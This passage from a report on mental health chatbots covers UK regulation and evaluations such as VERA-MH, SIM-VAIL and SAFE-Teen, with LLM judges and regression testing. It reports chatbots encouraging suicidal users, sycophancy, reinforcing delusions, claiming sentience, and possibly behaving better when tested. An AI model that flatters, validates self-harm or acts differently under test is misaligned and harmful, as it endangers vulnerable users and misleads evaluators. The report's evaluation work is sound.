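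Doubts at this stage do little harm, since no user loses a companion or has a course of support cut short. The foundation's example concerned ChatGPT rather than a bot for people with a skin condition, but it may still have been a sensible reason to pause, because a small charity would probably rely on a larger company's language model and might inherit its faults. The foundation could have tested for such faults by having simulated users with delusions talk to its bot at length. Meanwhile, people with vitiligo who wanted to talk to a chatbot at night could still use ChatGPT, which had prompted the foundation's concern.

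### Did the careful makers leave first?

Slingshot has argued for some time that regulation removes the wrong products. When Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, Slingshot blocked Ash users there and told them the law left "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm, according to Fortune (2025). Coder similarly argues that in Britain, companies that build mental health chatbots pay for clinical research and then face device rules, while general-purpose assistants avoid those rules because nobody markets them as treatment.

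Slingshot surveyed Ash's users after the UK withdrawal. According to Coder's slides, 27% turned to general-purpose AI and 26% went without support. The slides do not give the number of people surveyed or account for the remaining 47%, and Slingshot had an obvious interest in the result.

Withdrawing Ash could have made users more or less safe. In Slingshot's benchmark, the general-purpose models gave harmful replies three to eight times as often as Ash. If those rates held for finished products, the 27% were more likely to get a harmful reply when they raised a dangerous subject. The 26% who used nothing could no longer receive a harmful reply, but they lost any help Ash had given them. Nobody has measured how either group fared.

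The argument fits Woebot and Ash best, because Woebot had randomised trials and a script that clinicians could read in full, and Ash had a pilot and a large audit. It doesn't fit Koko's trial, which tested little beyond users' approval, or Yara, whose founder offered a warning but no measured results. Small companies may simply be more likely to leave the market, since they can't spread the cost of lawyers and clinical trials over hundreds of millions of users.

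The largest products that stayed on the market have had some testing too. By early 2026 OpenAI had tested ChatGPT extensively on suicide, delusions and emotional reliance, though mostly after the failures of 2025. Those tests are meant to catch bad replies, and they can't show whether talking to ChatGPT about depression makes people better. Some of the smaller apps still on sale may have had no serious testing. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, these apps do not have to meet any minimum safety standards.

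Limbic accepted the strict rules and stayed, so they did not drive out every careful company. Letting Ash remain in Britain under a wellbeing label would have kept one relatively well-tested chatbot available, but any competitor could have used the same label without evidence. A better criticism of the UK rules is that they depend so heavily on what a company claims. The maker of a general-purpose assistant does not have to claim a medical purpose, no matter how many people use it for support.

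In Britain, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, suggested stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and easy public access to information about devices and incidents, according to MLex. On 23 November the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service, opened a scheme in which developers and regulators will work out how to evaluate AI for mental health. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and acknowledges that some of these chatbots may be medical devices while others are not. The scheme could give a company like Slingshot the clearer route it wanted, but developers have to apply to join, and the maker of a general-purpose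 assistant has little reason to.

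## What safety tests find in mental health conversations

The MHRA's scheme can draw on tests that independent researchers have already run, ranging from single messages to simulated conversations of 20 or more exchanges. Most of the results were published after the first deaths and lawsuits. A test published before an incident suggests that the company could have foreseen the failure, but a later one may only show that researchers by then knew what to look for.

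### Single messages and fixed scripts

In *Chatbots and mental health*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and Oğuz‐Uğuralp (2023) sent crisis messages to companion apps and found that the apps often failed to recognise distress or respond to it properly. They also found signs of mental health crises in a "non-negligible minority" of real users' conversations. Evidence that people in crisis use companion apps was therefore public at least nine months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, and more than a year before Adam Raine's death, which Northeastern University dates to April 2025. The paper may have come too late to warn Chai, because the Belgian man's death became public in March 2023.

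Other researchers used scripts. *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* describes a test of mental health chatbots that were open to the public in September 2023. The researchers sent each chatbot the same series of patient messages, one at a time, regardless of its replies. This makes the chatbots easy to compare, but if one asks "Are you safe right now?", the next message in the script may ignore the question, which a real person might have answered.

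Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski published a larger study in August 2025, the month the Raines sued OpenAI. They tested 29 chatbots, 24 made for mental health and five general-purpose. The researchers sent them increasingly alarming messages based on the Columbia scale, a questionnaire clinicians use to judge suicide risk. None responded adequately. The researchers rated 14 as inadequate and 15 as marginal, meaning that the response fell short but did not seem to increase the danger. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), one chatbot answered "I think I will do it" with "It's great to see that you're determined!"

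Many of the chatbots failed at the simpler task of giving the right telephone number. Of the 23 that recommended emergency care, 18 first gave a number for the wrong country. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that even after the user named a country, only slightly more than half gave the right number. A developer could have found this fault by testing the chatbot as a user in Warsaw.

The finding that no chatbot was adequate depends partly on how strict the criteria were. The 14 inadequate ratings are more worrying. Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention told Scienceline that the test messages may not resemble what people really write. The study was published too late for the makers of Tessa or Character.AI to use, but a company could have tested its chatbot with the same messages in an afternoon in 2023.

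*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots agreed reasonably well with experts about very low and very high risk but could not reliably distinguish the levels in between. A test that uses fixed messages will miss this problem if every message is either cheerful or an explicit threat of suicide.

A single message can also reveal a fault outside the language model. Crisis Now describes a test in which someone told Claude that they were suicidal and needed help immediately. They received a notice that they had reached their message limit until 1 p.m. Many researchers test models through an API, the direct connection that companies offer to software developers, so they would never see that notice.

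### How a simulated conversation works

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Spring Health, an American mental health company, released the first version in October 2025, six months after Adam Raine died. Each run has four steps.

1. Clinicians write a profile of a person, with an age, a history, a level of suicide risk and a tendency to speak openly or to hold back.
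2. A language model plays that person and talks to the chatbot, adapting to its replies.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads the whole conversation and answers a series of mostly yes-or-no questions about it.
4. The program adds up the ratings from all the conversations.

The judge rates five things: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of what an AI should do. Suppose the simulated user is a retired carpenter who complains for seven messages that his daughter never calls, then mentions that he has given away all his tools. The chatbot praises his generosity. The judge first checks for the most serious fault, missing a sign of suicide risk. The chatbot missed one, so the judge rates its detection as having "high potential for harm" and moves on to the next of the five. Otherwise, the judge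 would have checked for milder faults and given the top rating, "best practice", only if it found none.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked whether the judge agreed with clinicians. They used 10 profiles to generate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each limited to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Six clinicians shared the work, and three of them rated each conversation independently. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

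α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, so they disagreed roughly a quarter as often as expected by chance. The judge scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view.

The clinicians gave the most dangerous rating 23.9% of the time. According to the judge, the chatbots' main fault was never properly asking whether the user was suicidal or in danger, which happened in half of the 90 conversations. The judge marked chatbots down for sharing information about suicide methods in only two conversations. A test that checked only for forbidden content would have passed nearly all of them.

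Spring Health has since enlarged the test. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) recommends two conversations of up to 30 turns with each of 100 profiles. But the test still covers only suicide risk, and the chatbot starts each conversation with no memory of the others.

### Risk that grows during a conversation

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test in which a simulated user tries to provoke an unsafe reply while staying in character. The researchers combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six aims, such as winning approval for a risky plan. They tested each of the 30 resulting profiles three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after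 10 turns.

The test checks for support that would be harmless to most people but reinforces a particular illness. For example, a user might say at 4 a.m. that she needs no sleep and will open three shops by Friday. The reply "I love your energy!" might not harm an excited entrepreneur, but it encourages someone in a manic episode.

A judge scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for users vulnerable to mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except among the Grok models.

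Claude models had played both the user and the judge, which might have favoured Claude. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9 (lower is better), which still beat every rival's score in the original test. But the researchers repeated only Sonnet's conversations, so nobody knows how its rivals would have scored with GPT-5 as the judge. Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs one of the lead researchers, and its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

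The simulated user was also pressing harder, so the rising scores don't prove that length alone makes a chatbot less safe. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The next five replies scored 0.41 points lower on average. This small improvement suggests that a chatbot's early mistakes influence its later ones.

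Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on a larger test, in which Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. However, most would still help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been obvious, sometimes while recommending support in the same reply. Emma's lawyers allege that Gemini did something similar. OpenAI said the results showed "encouraging progress", and Google said Gemini continues to improve.

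### Companion apps against general assistants

Most of these tests reach a model through its API, so they leave out the characters and instructions that make up a companion app. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the products as the public sees them. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They held 960 conversations of 20 turns each between May and July 2026 and published the results in October.

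The six simulated users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow. The user was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and had a plan in the other half. A judge looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging professional care. The table gives the share of conversations in which the judge found five or more instances.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
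|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Character.AI's "Therapist" did no better than its "Bully", although with only 120 conversations per character, the differences among the three characters could be due to chance. Grok did about as badly as the companion apps, so a chatbot can be dangerous even if it isn't sold as a companion. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

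The companion apps produced more harmful instances per conversation when the user had a suicide plan. Replika's count rose from 6 to 18, and the "Best Friend" count rose from about 11 to 21. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may detect harm more easily when the talk of suicide is more explicit. But GPT-5.5 improved at this stage under the same judge, so this is less likely to explain the whole increase.

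A chatbot could recognise a crisis and still be unsafe. Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but had one of the worst safety records.

These tests were run on newer models, long after the deaths in the lawsuits, so they can't show what those users experienced. Character.AI had also barred minors from open-ended chat by then, so the simulated teenagers on its platform presumably used accounts registered to adults.

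### Teenagers who refuse help

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions and ran 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each.

The test varies how a simulated user reacts to the same chatbot reply. For example, a simulated 15-year-old might ask whether he has bipolar disorder, and the chatbot says it can't diagnose him. The program copies the conversation at that point. In one copy the boy accepts the answer, and in another he writes "you're the only one I can ask, just tell me". Everything before that message is identical, so his reaction probably explains any difference in what the chatbot says next.

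When teenagers pushed back, failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points. When they refused a suggestion to seek help elsewhere, the rate of failing to discourage emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points. Many tests use a more cooperative user, so a chatbot that passes them may still fail when a teenager pushes back.

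Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the time. Adding an instruction that said the user was a teenager and advised how to respond lowered this to 24.9%. The instruction helped most with emotional dependence, where the failure rate fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without it.

The overall figures overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong. The researchers counted a scenario as a failure if the chatbot failed in any version of it, and each scenario had about nine versions. If a chatbot had a 5% chance of failing in each conversation, independently of the others, it would fail in about 37% of scenarios with nine versions. When the researchers counted teenagers' reactions to help separately, the failure rates without the extra instruction were 19.9% for those who accepted help and 23.7% for those who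 refused it.

Some chatbots save the reasoning they produce before replying, which can help explain why their replies fail. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't plan everything the situation called for, 58% failed. With a complete plan, 14% failed. Developers might therefore gain more from teaching a chatbot how to respond to warning signs than from making it more sensitive to them, although the cases with complete plans may have been easier.

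### Tests by people

Some testers still play the user themselves. In a test by the company Mpathic, trained psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots in which they show both open and subtle signs of risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) notes that the leading AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models.

Common Sense Media rated three mental health services for young people in May 2026. Its researchers opened test accounts for children aged 8 to 15 and exchanged more than 3,100 messages with five products between January and April. They began with ordinary worries such as stress at school and moved on to crises. Psychiatrists from Stanford reviewed the transcripts.

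| Service | What it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Human coaches, offered through schools, who get suggestions from an AI | Minimal |
| Alongside | A chatbot offered through schools, which alerts staff to danger | Low |
| Wysa | A chatbot app that anyone can download | Unacceptable |

The rating for Wysa covers its consumer app, which has more than 6 million users, but not the version it sells to schools and health services. According to Common Sense Media, the app celebrated weight loss after a tester had shown several signs of an eating disorder, and played an adult sexual game with a user posing as a 13-year-old. If a user mentioned suicide, the app asked what they had meant. Choosing the answer "You misunderstood" ended the safety questions, a flaw that a tester could have found by trying every answer.

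In the two school services, an adult phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of a simulated crisis. But Alongside's software labelled one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", which a busy counsellor might have believed. Sonar's rating is weak evidence about chatbots, because a person sends every message the student receives.

Common Sense Media gave all five companies its preliminary findings to review before publication. The other two apps, Earkick and Youper, which had more than 3 million reported users between them, disappeared from app stores during or soon after the testing, without notice to users or a public explanation. The report identifies kinds of failure but does not estimate how common they are, so the ratings depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment. The institute that produced the ratings takes money from industry, including the makers of some products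 it reviews, though it says companies have no influence on the results.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their own state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues told them to write more naturally and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. Many then left, apparently out of frustration.

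Clinicians have since given simulated users fairly good ratings. In SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians rated the simulated users' realism at 4.15 out of 5 on average. In the VERA-MH validation study, the typical rating was 4 for how the simulated users presented their problems and 3 for how they wrote. Clinicians complained that the simulated users repeated themselves.

A simulated user has to follow its profile as well as seem realistic. In the validation study, clinicians' ratings of openness matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, although most mismatches were by one level. If a simulated user who is supposed to hide his thoughts keeps revealing them, the test will be too easy.

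Clinicians know how patients talk in a consulting room, but patients may type differently to a chatbot at night. Stanford researcher Jared Moore, with Grabb and colleagues, tested commercial chatbots for *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) and found that several gave inappropriate replies. Moore later came to think that simulations weren't enough, according to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*.

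*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

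These 19 people are not typical users. Most of the logs came from people who already believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study therefore can't show how often such conversations happen, but testers can use it to design realistic simulations of them.

Simulated users usually have a mental health problem from the start of the conversation. In a separate set of interviews that Tech Policy Press describes, more than half of nine people who had developed delusions first used a chatbot for practical work. Jonathan Gavalas began with shopping and travel plans. A realistic test might therefore start with weeks of practical tasks, such as spreadsheets and recipes. Transluce has moved in this direction by making its simulated users more lifelike, using anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied from real conversations.

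### Can a language model judge the replies?

The four judges in the VERA-MH study caught 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated most dangerous. If clinicians found a dangerous failure in 48 of 200 conversations, a judge that caught 80% of them would miss about 10. The main judge raised false alarms about as often as it missed dangerous cases, so it is better at comparing two chatbots than at establishing that a particular conversation is safe.

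SAFE-Teen's judge agreed with most clinicians on 91% of the items they checked, but most of those items were about whether a safety rule applied to the conversation. Only 58 were about whether the chatbot had responded well, which is harder to judge. The alpha for those 58 was 0.66, below the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues treat as reliable.

Liao and colleagues asked six experts to approve the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they do not report checking the ratings by the judge model, GPT-5.4, against clinicians' ratings. One of the chatbots GPT-5.4 rated was its successor, GPT-5.5. Bias in the judge probably doesn't explain the very large gap between the companion apps and the safest assistants, but it could explain a small difference between GPT-5.5 and a rival.

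Clinicians don't always agree on how safe or good a chatbot's reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies for safety and quality. Their agreement scored between 0.087 and 0.295, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is barely acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person talking, and the third gave more weight to culture.

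The clinicians in the VERA-MH study probably agreed so much more closely because they answered narrow questions. "Did the chatbot give a crisis number?" leaves less room for opinion than a five-point quality scale. They also worked for the same company, trained together and got feedback between batches. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but other psychiatrists might want different rules.

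### Do chatbots behave differently in a test?

A chatbot that recognised a test might behave better than usual, which would make its score too high. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being audited. This is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot could detect something artificial in a conversation and adjust its reply without saying so.

Testers can mix simulated conversations with anonymised real ones and check whether the model can tell them apart. A company can also compare its test scores with how the chatbot responds to real users, as OpenAI has done with some of its updates. Outside researchers rarely have the data for this.

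### Twenty exchanges or twenty thousand messages

Liao and colleagues settled on conversations of 20 exchanges, or 40 messages, because their trial conversations had usually stopped developing after about 15 exchanges. But a simulated user has only its profile to draw on, while a real user may return the next day with something new to discuss, such as a quarrel with her sister. The logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied averaged about 20,600 messages per person across many conversations, roughly 500 times as many as in one simulated conversation.

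In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of conversation length more directly. They inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, at different points in therapy transcripts and artificial conversations, then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of suicidal statements that were found with the share of flagged statements that were suicidal.

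Models of every family did worse when the statement came later in the conversation, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average at 200 turns. The researchers tested the 12 best models with up to 1,500 turns and found that accuracy depended on the conversation's content as well as its length. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost accuracy in therapy conversations, but much less in conversations designed to mislead the model.

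This is good evidence of the weakness OpenAI admitted in August 2025, but the evidence came almost a year later. It also covers only detection, and Grok's results show that a chatbot can detect a crisis and still respond terribly.

Tests could also span several conversations. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support (2026)* describes a test in which a simulated patient attends a series of therapy sessions. The program measures the patient's symptoms before each session and invents what happens to them in the following week. Such a test could show whether a chatbot notices a gradual decline, which was Joe Braidwood's main worry about Yara.

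### Which failures a test could have caught

The table sorts the main failures by the simplest test that could have found each one. "One message" includes opening an account and sending a few unrelated messages.

| Case | Main failure | Basis | Simplest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Diet advice for people with eating disorders | NEDA's partial admission and outside tests | One message |
| Chai | Information about suicide methods | Journalists' tests | One message |
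| Replika before February 2023 | No barrier to children | Regulator's finding | One message |
| Replika's update | Cold replies to attached users | Research finding | One message |
| GPT-4o's April 2025 update | Approval of harmful ideas | OpenAI's admission | One message |
| Meta's AI characters | Rules that allowed romantic replies to children | Meta's admission | One message, graded by better rules |
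| Gemini on a school laptop | A way around the school's block | Allegation | One message |
| ChatGPT in the Raine case | Unsafe replies late in a conversation | Allegation, after which OpenAI admitted the general weakness | Long conversation |
| Gemini in the Gavalas case | Support for a growing delusion | Allegation | Long conversation |
| Yara AI | Missing a user's gradual decline | Founder's judgment | Long conversation, over several sessions |
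| Character.AI | Attachment that displaced family and school | Allegation | Real users over time |
| Koko | Sympathy that felt sterile | Co-founder's account | Real users over time |
| Ash | A private code that hid self-harm | Slingshot's audit | Real users over time |

Woebot is not included because its maker closed it for reasons other than a harmful output. Slingshot's withdrawal of Ash from the UK was also unrelated to the private code.

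A single message would have tested how Character.AI responded to a plain statement of suicidal intent. Reproducing the Chai user's delusion would have taken a long conversation. Only real users could show how many people would grieve after Replika's update.

The table probably makes simple failures look more common than they are. A single shocking reply is easy to show in a screenshot, and journalists can reproduce it. When a chatbot slowly makes someone lonelier, there is much less to show, and the user may never connect the loneliness to the chatbot.

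Finding a fault was also easier for some companies than for others. Anyone could have tested a chatbot with a single message in 2023. Automated tests with simulated users were not yet standard then, and VERA-MH did not exist when Jonathan Gavalas died. But OpenAI and Google could have paid people to hold long test conversations with their chatbots, like the ones Mpathic's psychologists hold.

The main failures were all foreseeable, though some of the details were not. No tester would have guessed that a man would offer his life in return for a stable climate, or that the word "eudaimonia" would keep recurring in a 15-year-old's last conversations. But testers could have exposed the failures by simulating a user who grew steadily more hopeless and checking whether the chatbot went along with it.

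NEDA has the best claim to have been surprised, if Cass never told it about the upgrade. Cass knew what it had added.

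## How model changes escape earlier testing

Cass knew what it had added to Tessa, but the published trial could not show the risks of the addition, because the researchers had tested the chatbot without it. A test result applies only to the version tested, and companies can change the underlying model, its training, the standing instructions, the filters or the memory features, or add a component such as a search tool, without changing the chatbot's name.

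The cases show four ways that earlier test results stopped applying to a product. Tessa's vendor added a generative component to a scripted chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI retuned GPT-4o partly for users' approval, and its tests did not measure the flattery that resulted. Replika's maker removed a feature soon after a regulator's order, which left little time to test the replacement. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, the model itself had not changed, but its users had to move to models that behaved differently.

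Each route calls for a different remedy. Notice from Cass would have helped NEDA, whereas OpenAI needed better release tests for its own update. Luka needed a plan for switching off a feature quickly. Vendors usually know in advance when a model will be retired, so they can prepare for it.

### Are newer versions safer?

Newer models are usually better at noticing danger, but they are not reliably safer. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, thousands of users protested that its successors lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that complaint by running 14 scripts of ten user messages five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies out of 10.

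Empathy scores barely differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 to 9.20, but advice safety, which falls when a chatbot gives advice it should leave to a professional, dropped from 9.70 to 9.28. In a script about a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection early on, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini did worse on advice safety, scoring 7.64 against GPT-4o's 9.68. Keeman and Keeman used their own scoring tool. They also tested the smallest GPT-5 model, and disappointed users may have had a different one in mind.

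Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated man who grows steadily more suspicious of technology. Each message represented one day. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat his beliefs as a possible sign of illness. GPT-4o began on day 22, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, and the three Claude 4.5 models between days 3 and 6. Claude Sonnet 4 never did, although the older Claude Haiku 3.5 did on day 22.

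Recognising the illness also didn't guarantee a safe response. GPT-5.1 never advised the man to take a break from the chatbot, while GPT-4o did so once, on day 28. Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have given different dates.

Some comparisons show newer models doing worse. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. GPT-4o gave 52 harmful replies and GPT-5 gave 63. Stamatis and colleagues later repeated the Center's method with three versions of GPT-5. On suicide and self-harm, the share of harmful replies rose from 12% for GPT-5 to 44% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 29% for GPT-5.2. Most of the researchers in this second study work for Slingshot, and they tested the models without ChatGPT's extra safeguards.

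GPT-5 did much better in their test than in the Center's, where more than half of its replies were harmful. The two teams may have graded replies differently, or they may have tested different versions of GPT-5, since the name alone doesn't identify the version.

OpenAI's own scores also go up and down across models. The table shows the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules when four of its Instant models held long conversations with simulated users, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

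| Subject | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 81.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Self-harm | 84.2% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

Unsafe replies on self-harm rose from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 to 8.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI knew about the first part of this decline in safety when it released GPT-5.3 in March 2026. It had designed that version to give fewer caveats because the previous model could seem "overly cautious or preachy", VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledged lower self-harm scores on two kinds of test, but said the company had seen no increase in bad replies during trials with real users.

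Those trials are only partly reassuring. OpenAI had warned four months earlier, in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), that such measurements have wide error bars because the trials are small and bad replies in sensitive conversations are rare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. It also warns against comparing scores from different reports. For example, GPT-5.2's self-harm score was 92.0% in the March report and 97.6% in the May one. The model may have changed after its launch, since OpenAI compares each new model with the latest versions of its older ones, or the test may have changed.

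### When an update takes away support

An update can pass every safety test and still hurt people who relied on the old version. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) use the term AI-DICE for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when a mental health chatbot closes or gets worse. They compare it to the abandonment a patient may feel when a therapist ends treatment without preparing them for it.

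Kelly and colleagues sort these events by whether the developer planned the change and whether users knew it was coming. They call a planned change that users don't know about a "silent discontinuation", and their examples include model updates and safety patches. Replika's update fits this description.

They recommend telling users from the start that the service may end, then giving a minimum notice period with repeated reminders. Before it closes, the chatbot should gradually prepare users to use on their own the skills it has helped them practise. Users should be able to download their conversations and a coping plan, and those at high risk should get more help with the transition. If a sudden closure is unavoidable, the chatbot can still explain why and direct people to other support. Much of this has to work automatically because many services have no clinicians.

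Kelly and colleagues don't say how long the notice should be, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework. They also call the Belgian man who died a teenager, though he was in his thirties. Their advice is sensible, but there is little evidence yet of how much distress it would prevent.

### Fixing the version

A vendor can prevent unexpected model updates by keeping its chatbot on a dated version of the model, which developers call pinning. It also has to freeze the instructions, filters and memory settings, because an old model with new instructions is still an untested combination.

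Pinning a model version works only while the model maker still offers it. Keeman and Keeman report that OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o from its API starting in February, though they could still use the model for their study. A few weeks' notice gives a vendor little time to test a replacement and adjust its filters, so vendors should start testing a successor while the old model still has months left.

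A vendor can avoid forced retirement by running an openly available model on its own computers. It then has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

### Regression tests and release thresholds

A regression test can show whether an update has broken something, but the vendor needs to decide beforehand what result would stop the release. Otherwise, people who want to release the update can decide afterwards that a lower score is good enough.

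An average score can hide a serious loss. The developers of *aipsy-judge* (2026), a language model that grades chatbots for psychological safety, retrained it to catch more bad replies. The share it caught rose from 22% to 40%, but the new version stopped filling in the field that marks a conversation as a crisis. Its agreement with the reference answers on that field fell from 0.65 to 0.03, almost the level of chance. The next version restored the crisis field but judged advice too harshly, which a third version mostly corrected. A vendor that uses a model as a judge therefore has to keep the judge's version constant too, or it may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the chatbot.

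OpenAI looks for regressions in some of its evaluations with the exact McNemar test, a statistical method that counts only the prompts on which two versions differ. Suppose both versions answer 60 prompts and differ on nine, with only the old version safe on eight and only the new version safe on one. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the new version is worse. For a split of six to one, the figure is 12.5%, so it would not count as a regression.

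A small test can easily miss a real decline because the difference may not reach statistical significance. Unsafe replies on emotional reliance rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. The vendor of a chatbot that people use in a crisis should have to show that an update is about as safe as the old version, not just that nobody has proved it worse.

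Comparing each version only with the one before it can also let safety decline gradually. GPT-5.5 scored about one percentage point lower than GPT-5.3 on self-harm, but six points lower than GPT-5.2. A vendor can avoid this by also comparing each update with the best earlier version.

Someone should read the failed replies before anyone acts on a score. When GPT-5.5's score on hateful content fell, OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow.

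### Staged release

In a staged release, a vendor gives an update to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. The vendor might start with 1% of users, move to 10% after a week, and go back to the old version if dangerous replies exceed a set limit.

Releasing an update to a small share of users first works better for a large company than for a small charity. If a charity's chatbot has 400 conversations a month, a 10% stage would include 40 of them. In Slingshot's random sample, about 1% of conversations involved suicide or self-injury. At that rate, there is about a two in three chance that none of the 40 would. The charity might discover that the update was slow or confusing, but it would learn almost nothing about how the chatbot handled a crisis. A vendor with many customers could combine their results and share them.

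### Change plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets device makers agree on some future changes with it in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides such a plan into the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan as part of the device application. The maker can then make the agreed changes without a new application for each one.

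Yoo (2025) dates the first version of this guidance to December 2024 and the current one to 18 August 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) thinks these plans may be particularly useful for AI devices that their makers expect to change over time.

A chatbot maker could use a plan to move to a newer dated version of the same model if that version passed specified tests. Changes that the model maker had not yet designed would be harder to cover. Adding generated replies to a scripted chatbot like Tessa would probably be too large a change, because it would remove the main reason for trusting the original. Most of the chatbots in these cases were not authorised devices, so no regulator had agreed such a plan with their makers. But a deployer can put a similar plan in its contract.

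### A small charity's contract and test day

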